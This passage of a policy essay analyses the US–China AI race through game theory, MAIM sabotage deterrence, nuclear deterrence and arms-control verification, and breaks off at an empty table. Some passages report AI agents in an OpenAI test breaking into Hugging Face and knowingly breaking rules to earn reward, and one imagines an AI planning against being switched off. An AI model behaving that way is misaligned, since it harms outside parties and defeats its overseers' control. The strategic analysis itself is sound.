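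If instead no team knows any team's capability, even its own, care settles at 1 ÷ (*n* × *e*) for *n* teams, up to a maximum of 1. This assumes that capability varies as widely as care does. The table gives the average chance of disaster under the same assumption.

| Competitors | Strong enmity (*e* = 1), capabilities unknown | Strong enmity, capabilities known | Weaker enmity (*e* = 0.5), capabilities unknown | Weaker enmity, capabilities known |
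|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous because the leading teams are likely to be closer together. Information about rivals' progress also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is just behind can tell that taking a little less care would put it ahead.

The result about information can be reconciled with the Cold War, when satellites helped to end the missile-gap scare by showing Americans that they were far ahead. In this model, a leader who knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win. The model also doesn't cover information about whether a rival is keeping a promise to pause, which players in a stag hunt need.

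### Racing towards a likely disaster

It seems natural that a big enough disaster would frighten everyone into stopping. David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs both countries *D*. In a winner-takes-all race:

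leader's payoff = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ *π*, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the suicide region.

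For example, if *π* is 0.8 and *I* is 10, a country deploys once the AI is worth 12.5. If a disaster would cause a loss of 100, deploying is worthwhile only above 37.5, and if the loss would be 1,000, only above 262.5. The country still deploys at 12.5 in both cases, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits survives. Only striking brings on the harm of nuclear war, so the greater that harm, the less attractive a first strike becomes.

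Tan also considers a country or company that thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 90 per cent and the rival's at 80 per cent. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, going first instead of letting the rival do so reduces the expected harm by 100 units. The more such a country or company fears AI, the harder it races. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

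The risk of disaster cancels out only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same risk. This is the column of the stag hunt table where China races. The United States gets −18 there by racing and −26 by pausing, and the disaster accounts for 18 of the loss either way. The philosophy teacher's argument relies on the other column, where China pauses. The two authors disagree mainly about what the rival will do. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable before a race begins, but thinks this one has already begun.

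His result also fails if one country's pause makes the other more careful, as in the chicken table, and it weakens if the loser gets a share of the benefits. If the loser received 40 per cent of the AI's value, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. With an equal split, neither country would gain by going first. The Lowy Institute's short version of the argument, written for policymakers, describes the prize as "theoretically, the world", and the case for racing at any risk holds only if the prize is close to that.

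Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary more of these conditions at once. They assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, then change the size of the lead, the prize and the harm from a catastrophe. Both countries race when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe. In another case the country ahead pauses, but the one behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. Roussel and colleagues find only limited room for a mutual pause at present, though they expect more as leaders take the risk more seriously. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

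### What the games leave out

In all of these two-player games, each country is a single player. The American government owned its atomic bombs, but private companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and decide when to release it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one among about five companies and one between the United States and China. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models to the government 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary. A president who wanted to pause AI development would have to restrain several competing firms as well as reach an understanding with Beijing.

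The firms also have customers for their models, whereas nobody earns money from a warhead in a silo. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts a legal brief in the morning and can write fraudulent emails at noon. A pause would therefore deprive both countries of useful applications even if both kept to it. If it reduced each country's payoff by 5, through lost medicines and economic growth, the risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt would rise from 10 to 15 per cent. However, the losing country might still benefit from the winner's discoveries, which makes losing less frightening.

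AI is also easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki weapon, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Running it on a large scale still takes many advanced chips, which China has trouble getting. Rivals can also catch up without theft. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos, its model that finds and exploits software flaws, within six to eighteen months. Such short leads make winning less valuable, which by Tan's formula should make rivals rush less. They also make it harder to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, doubts that anyone could fully control the components of AI weapons, because they are already widely available and easy to hide.

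No one can point to an event that would mark the arrival of AGI as clearly as a nuclear test marks the arrival of a bomb. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, yet a few researchers say AGI has already arrived. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI is hard to count and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, so each side could enter a confrontation believing it would win. The nuclear competition was also hard to measure, although money, launchers, weapons and explosive power could each be counted. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, complained that people used the phrase "arms race" without saying which of these they were counting.

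The advantage from winning is just as uncertain. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years but could not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Some analysts think superintelligence would be different because it might find every missile submarine or build an impenetrable missile defence. In a paper in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes. Niall Ferguson points to the 2026 war with Iran, in which AI helped American forces hit many targets quickly but could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. His example is evidence about today's AI, while the argument that winning would be decisive concerns systems that do not exist. Even a false belief in a decisive advantage could start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt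 that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI research, but think an attack would be more likely if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

The largest difference is that the danger may come from a country's own AI system. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe a new version of Schelling's burglar, in which people fear that an AI will take control and the AI plans for the possibility that they will switch it off. Each side might then have a reason to act first.

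In a much smaller incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as evidence that some AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them in order to earn a reward, the score they are trained to seek. The incident shows that a leading developer's own systems can attack another company with no foreign rival involved, but it is not evidence that an AI could take over a country.

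### Détente first, or politics first?

Niall Ferguson worries most about how the race looks to China's leaders. He compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. China is behind in advanced chips and AI models, and he thinks its leaders may reasonably fear an American cyberattack that they could not answer. They might then act first by taking control of the sea around Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He thinks they could do this without invading, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports.

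Ferguson wants détente, with the United States restraining itself and both it and China agreeing to AI arms control. He also wants them to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. The Soviet Union refused to discuss arms limits until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China needs limits now because it is behind.

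His own comparison counts against this. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, rejected the plan and built its own bomb. The Soviets suspected that it would preserve the American lead, and China could suspect the same of a freeze on AI.

The strategist Colin Gray would have objected to this approach. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) accepted that there was some reason to speak of a nuclear arms race, but agreed with Wohlstetter that the term was as misleading as it was informative. In a passage in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2021), he criticised theorists for concentrating "far too heavily" on how each side's weapons provoked the other to arm. He thought states armed because of political quarrels, and that limiting weapons would not end those quarrels. Paul Warnke, later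 President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, took the opposite view and compared the two powers to "apes on a treadmill", as the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts. If Warnke was right, one side could slow the race by slowing its own buildup.

Dodge and Hochberg apply Gray's argument to AI. They think the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that China would cheat on any agreement while American companies obeyed it. They want Washington to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips and tools it needs. If China's leaders are as frightened as Ferguson believes, this policy would frighten them more.

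Gavin's history of the Cold War also puts politics before weapons, but it supports diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin before they agreed to limit missiles. Taiwan is the closest equivalent today, and by this reasoning an understanding about the island would do more for peace than a limit on AI models.

The Cold War record supports a weaker version of this claim. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their agreements in May 1972, less than a year after the four occupying powers had settled the status of Berlin, which eased the dispute most likely to cause a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. But their rivalry continued, and Nixon had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, only weeks before the signing. The two powers had set up the hotline in 1963, before the Berlin settlement.

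Gray's argument also concerns weapons that are dangerous because an enemy might use them. Britain, for example, has never needed an arms control treaty to feel safe from French missiles. A settlement over Taiwan would remove much of the danger of an American or Chinese attack, but it would not make either country's AI systems easier to control.

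## Can a rival's AI project be deterred as a nuclear attack was?

A government that cannot persuade a rival to pause could threaten to wreck the rival's project. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that governments would end up making this threat and that it might keep the peace. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

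They argue that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Russia, for example, would hardly trust an American promise to use such a system peacefully. The state might also lose control of its system, which would endanger its rivals as much as itself. Both dangers give rivals a reason to stop the project before it is finished.

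In their critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any country could get that far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the gap could widen quickly once AI systems do AI research without people, a stage they call an intelligence recursion.

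The threats form an escalation ladder like Kahn's, rising from spying and covert interference with a model's training to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that a state expecting such sabotage might abandon a unilateral bid for supremacy. The 2025 paper also recommended talks about which projects are unacceptable, and ways of distinguishing them from data centres that only serve customers.

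### An attack before the weapon exists

Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to destroy a society that has attacked it, whereas under MAIM it threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before anyone has used it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, but strategists usually reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack. Sabotaging an unfinished project is closer to the preventive war that Brodie rejected, though his objection applies less strongly to a cyberattack that spoils a few weeks of work than to a missile strike. Unlike China, Russia and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

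MAIM also reverses the advice of Wohlstetter and Schelling, who wanted each side's weapons to be hard to destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to stay exposed to attack, so they advise governments against hardening data centres in ways that a rival might take as a bid for dominance. They also want new data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. By Wohlstetter's reasoning, a threatening and exposed project resembles the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike early.

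RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the American AI industry resilient, modelling their approach on the changes that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

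Whether a state should protect its AI project from attack depends on what a finished superintelligence could do. If it would let its owner dominate everyone else, a well-protected project would make rivals more desperate, and they might attack something other than the project. If the advantage would be smaller or short-lived, protecting the project gives rivals less reason to attack it.

### A trigger both sides can see

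Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion involving thousands of AI systems. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that nobody would see a clear starting point. AI already helps researchers, and its share of the work is likely to rise gradually. A company that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if that was not its aim. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge these changes from a distance.

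After the first Soviet atomic test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, probably no comparable evidence will reveal the first superintelligence, and neither side is likely to know when AI has really begun to improve itself recursively.

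In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes that poor visibility can cause. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was about to pull ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better way of using them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

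Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 200 large AI projects were such bids. A service that recognised nine in ten of the bids and mistook one in ten of the ordinary projects for bids would raise 28 alarms, 19 of them false, and miss one real bid. Like Schelling's radar operators, it could miss fewer real threats only by accepting more false alarms.

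Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened states towards early attacks with or without MAIM.

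That last point is a fair answer to those who blame MAIM for the danger, but it does not help governments detect what their rivals are doing. The comparison with cyberattacks is less convincing. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but a recursion could begin inside a data centre without any visible change. China has also hidden malicious software in American infrastructure without provoking a serious response, so a vague line may only deter acts that clearly cross it.

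More spying would help, but agents who get close enough to monitor a project can also steal from it, and the other side cannot easily tell which they are doing. The 2025 paper suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten sabotage.

### Knowing who is responsible

A government that wants to stop a dangerous project first has to find out who is running it. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks this is easier for China for now, because security at American companies is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state that watches for spies. But Chinese firms publish many of their models, which helps outsiders follow their progress.

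The victim of sabotage may also be unable to tell who did it, which Wildeford and Delaney raised as a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nobody has to identify the saboteur, because the aim is to stop the project, and sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not anyone knows who did it.

This answer works as long as the sabotage succeeds, but it fits badly with another part of the proposal, in which early, mild attacks are supposed to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A company whose training run fails mysteriously may blame its own engineers, and a government that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. Russia might have more reason than China to attack American projects, since it has little hope of competing in AI. If Russia did so and the United States blamed China, the United States would misread the warning, and the mistake could start a conflict with China.

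### Stopping a project or only slowing it

AI companies already have some protection against sabotage because they watch training closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can usually return to an earlier copy if somebody interferes. Destroying equipment is also harder than it sounds. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI companies spread different kinds of hardware over many buildings. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on at a slower pace.

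Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and gets sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

The objection can be put in numbers. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a state and that finishing the project will cost another 5. If the state is sure that a rival will attack, it should hold back when the attack's chance of success is above:

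1 − (value of holding back + cost of finishing + other harm from the attack) ÷ value of winning

| Value of holding back | Other harm from the attack | Chance of success that sabotage needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0 | 45 | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 55% |
| 40 | 45 | 10% |

The first row is the case the RAND analysts describe, where sabotage has to be nearly certain to work. In the second row, the attacker also does damage unrelated to the project. MIRI expects MAIM to need this kind of punishment and warns that it is much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

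The other two rows help explain why Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage does not have to be perfect. They want to steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and towards slower development that others can tolerate. If that is worth 40 to the rival, sabotage with a 55 per cent chance of success is enough. Defending a project also takes money and staff that the rival would rather use for research.

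It is unclear how long such deterrence would last. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a determined country could move its work into hardened underground sites or divide training among many places, though a rival might catch up in the time this took. Delaney also suggests that China could claim to have planted hidden flaws in an American model. Even if the claim were false, American commanders might not trust the model with weapons.

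Sabotage might also make an AI system more dangerous. The Modern War Institute article, which is about AI in nuclear command systems, warns that corrupted data could weaken the safeguards that keep a system in line with its owner's intentions. It also predicts that nuclear powers might eventually declare some kinds of tampering off limits. A model in training could likewise become more dangerous if an intruder damaged its safeguards and left its abilities intact.

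### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Attacking a data centre in Texas would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. China could not easily make clear that the attack was limited, because its longest-range missiles normally carry nuclear warheads and American officers would have minutes to guess whether the incoming ones did. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" with no serious consequences. American leaders might therefore expect it to back down.

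Doubt about whether the attacker would dare to strike weakens the threat as much as doubt about whether its methods would work. In the example above, suppose American leaders thought there was only an even chance that China would attack. Even if an attack was certain to stop the project, continuing would be worth 45 to them, assuming the attack did no other harm. They would hold back only if restraint was worth more than 45.

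Supporters of MAIM answer that a government can start low on the escalation ladder. Cyberattacks are already common, and each further step would show that the attacker was serious. Ideas about what is acceptable can also change quickly, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Nitze's doubts about step-by-step escalation apply here, since a state that thought its rival was weeks from dominating it would have little patience for small steps.

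Rehman and his colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each government would probably make this argument about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

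Delaney tried to quantify these doubts. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gave a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected this, would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this would happen. The three estimates are one analyst's guesses, and adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39 per cent, while subtracting ten from each lowers it to 15 per cent.

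### A reason to hold back

Schelling held that every deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack if the other side complies. MAIM requires that promise too, but a country that stops its own project must also believe that its rival will not race ahead. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while continuing its own. He expects that if China were frightened enough to use sabotage, it would also be willing to accept limits on itself.

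Promises about what happens after somebody wins are harder to make. The United States might promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could enforce that promise once the United States was far stronger than everyone else. Delaney suggests training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a model without this rule, though he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible when rivals cannot make such promises credible.

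Their paper opposes racing but does not reject deterrence. They argue that a country can influence whether its rival races, mainly by offering cooperation and perhaps with "carefully crafted deterrence measures". Racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. The table gives them some support. Raising the value of restraint from 0 to 40 lowers by 40 percentage points the chance of success that sabotage needs, without threatening to damage anything else.

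Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to reach that kind of cooperation. They expect governments to accept inspections only when the alternative is worse, so the threat of sabotage would have to come first. The verification methods they have in mind are still at an early stage. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would also mean giving up some benefits of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes further and would replace mutual threats with an agreed halt to dangerous advances.

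### Would nuclear weapons protect the loser?

If the loser of an AI race could still destroy the winner's cities, the winner could not simply dictate terms. Delaney treats this as the main reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring total dominance, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would bring it. The winner's power over the loser would depend on whether AI could take away the loser's second-strike capability.

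Some nuclear forces are much easier to find than others. Satellites located missile silos decades ago, so the missiles in them would escape destruction mainly by launching before an attacker's warheads arrive. Missiles on trucks or trains are harder to find because they can move. Submarines at sea are the hardest to find because radio waves and light barely penetrate seawater.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) believes that AI can now help track moving targets, including submarines and many missiles, by combining information from satellites, drones and hacked phones. He compares this to the phone apps of American car insurers, which record how customers brake and turn and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The analogy works better for a missile truck, whose crew may carry phones and drive familiar roads, than for a submarine, which sends almost no signals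 for weeks. To find a submarine, an attacker would have to detect faint traces such as its wake and tiny changes in water temperature.

The attacker would also have to find nearly all the submarines at once. The table shows the chance of destroying every submarine at sea if each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | All 5 destroyed | All 10 destroyed |
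|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

A single American missile submarine carries twenty missiles with several warheads each, so an attacker that failed to destroy one submarine could lose dozens of cities. But a new way of detecting submarines might work against all of them or none, in which case having ten is not much safer than having five.

Missile defence could stop some of the warheads that survived a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of a force of 400 warheads, and interceptors stopped 80 per cent of the remaining 20, four would get through. In the 1960s Kent had found that offsetting such defences cost less than building them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.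 If the side striking first had needed to spend three dollars on missile defence to cancel out each dollar its rival spent on missiles, a tenfold saving would reduce that to thirty cents.

This forecast depends on manufacturing as much as on AI. A country would still have to build and test thousands of interceptors and missiles, and its rivals could watch it do so. Those rivals would have several years to add warheads or decoys before the system was ready.

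A cyberattack would be quicker if it worked. The attacker might try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the crews. Delaney points out that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and he thinks that even unusual methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. An attacker could not rehearse against the real system, so it would learn whether its plan worked only after starting a nuclear war.

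According to the Modern War Institute article, AI will help those who hide as well as those who search. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and a country could feed false images into its rival's satellites. In Ukraine, both armies already use decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Bracken himself writes that no technical advantage lasts long, because others copy it or find a way to counter it.

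Much of the disagreement is over how far ahead one country would be. If two countries have similar AI, the hiding side can probably keep up. If one is several years ahead, the other might not know what to hide from. Analysts are also describing different systems. Bracken discusses technology already in use, while others have a future superintelligence in mind.

A country that merely feared losing its nuclear deterrent could still make the world more dangerous by building more weapons or planning to launch them at the first warning. It might also let machines retaliate for it, much as Kahn's imagined Doomsday Machine would have. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for ordering a strike if an attack cuts off the country's leaders. North Korea said in 2022 that its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered their command system.

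If nuclear arsenals survive, they would also complicate MAIM. The loser of an AI race would have some protection from its own weapons and so less need for sabotage, and the leader's weapons would make sabotage more dangerous.

### What governments have adopted

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM or said what level of AI development would lead it to attack. American restrictions on chip exports slow Chinese projects, but they are trade controls rather than threats of sabotage. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, which is hard to reconcile with mutual restraint. Biden and Xi's agreement that humans, not AI, should control nuclear launches does not cover sabotage of AI projects. Russia's position on human control is less clear.

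Hendrycks and Khoja assume that intelligence agencies are already studying rivals' AI projects and preparing ways to disrupt them, since that is the agencies' job. This is plausible, and such preparations would give governments the means to sabotage a project in a crisis. They would not yet deter a rival, because a rival that does not know about a threat has no reason to change its plans.

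## Which arms-control tools could work for AI?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on its own AI development that the other could verify. Incident warnings and verifiable limits would both count as arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense, and so would safety measures that one side takes alone in the hope that the other will follow.

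### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, not a figure from a technical expert.

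If instruments recorded 30 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections a year would have a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and seven would have a 23 per cent chance. If the cheater tested once a year for five years, the chances of catching at least one test would rise to 41 and 74 per cent. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but whether either number is enough cannot be calculated. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests.

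Daley applies this history to a possible agreement on AI. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors check it. This would let both countries continue training while making it hard for either to surprise the other. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for a visit if something looked wrong.

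Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. In the table, a run that must be declared takes 100,000 chips 100 days, and each chip with its cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts. The last two columns assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Chips | Power | Days needed now | Days needed a year later | Days needed two years later |
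|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 100 | 33 | 11 |
| 30,000 | 45 MW | 333 | 111 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 1,000 | 333 | 111 |

A site that draws 150 megawatts is easy to find, while one that draws 15 looks like many ordinary data centres. A cheater who hid in the smaller site would need almost three years to finish the run. If he waited two years for better algorithms before starting, he would finish sooner, on day 841. The run would then use only a ninth of the original computation, which would put it below the threshold for declaration. The two governments would have to keep lowering that threshold, and each reduction would bring more ordinary commercial work under inspection.

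Monitors also can't see an algorithm from outside, and a stolen copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run.

Nuclear inspectors had physical evidence. Under the 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet found evidence of danger that all experts would accept. Daley's scheme partly avoids this problem because it measures the training run rather than the model.

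His main worry is spying. Records of chip use could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival could also store the records and learn more from them later with better AI. The inspected country would therefore restrict what it hands over, the other side would become less sure and ask for more, and opponents of the agreement in both countries would cite the remaining doubt. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban had similarly argued that a country could hide a test by muffling the explosion in a huge underground cavern. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering.

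Daley proposes monitoring that reveals little beyond whether a country is complying, and that lets the inspected country check what information the monitors took away. Chips might use cryptography to prove how they were used without disclosing the training process. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state. Baker (2023) was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and thought that with enough preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also considers verification potentially workable, but notes that it is harder for a country to prove that it is not doing something than to prove that it is.

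An international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades testing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Because preparation takes time, Daley wants governments, companies and scientists to begin similar trials for AI now, in much shorter cycles. He also wants monitoring to work during training, because finding a banned model after someone has trained and copied it would be too late for a warning.

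AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all. An unchecked promise about AI would be riskier than the ban on biological weapons if a secret training run could decide the race. But a country that expected to win that way would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley concedes that his proposal assumes both sides want warning more than concealment.

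### A channel for AI incidents

A government attacked by a rival's AI system may want to know whether anyone ordered the attack. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue covers AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability.

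On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government appears to have said publicly that it has used the incident channel.

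An AI safety channel between the United States and China would be of little use if the governments had nothing to report. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in the two countries do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires these companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central body of AI safety specialists.

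The attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July shows how this could matter. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report says the company only found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington for an explanation and waited a week for one.

Even so, a message saying "we did not order this and are investigating" might stop a hasty response. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so the recipient would soon want evidence, such as the agents' records. The United States could make the channel more useful by requiring its companies to keep and report such records, which it can do without China's consent.

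Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, since governments are still working out what they want to do with it. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of caps. The channel and the dialogue both fit that description.

### Which safety techniques can rivals share?

The Pentagon hoped that the Soviet Union would copy its coded locks, which made a bomb safer without making it more destructive. Many AI safety techniques, however, would help a rival compete as well as making its AI safer.

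| Technique | What it helps to prevent | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
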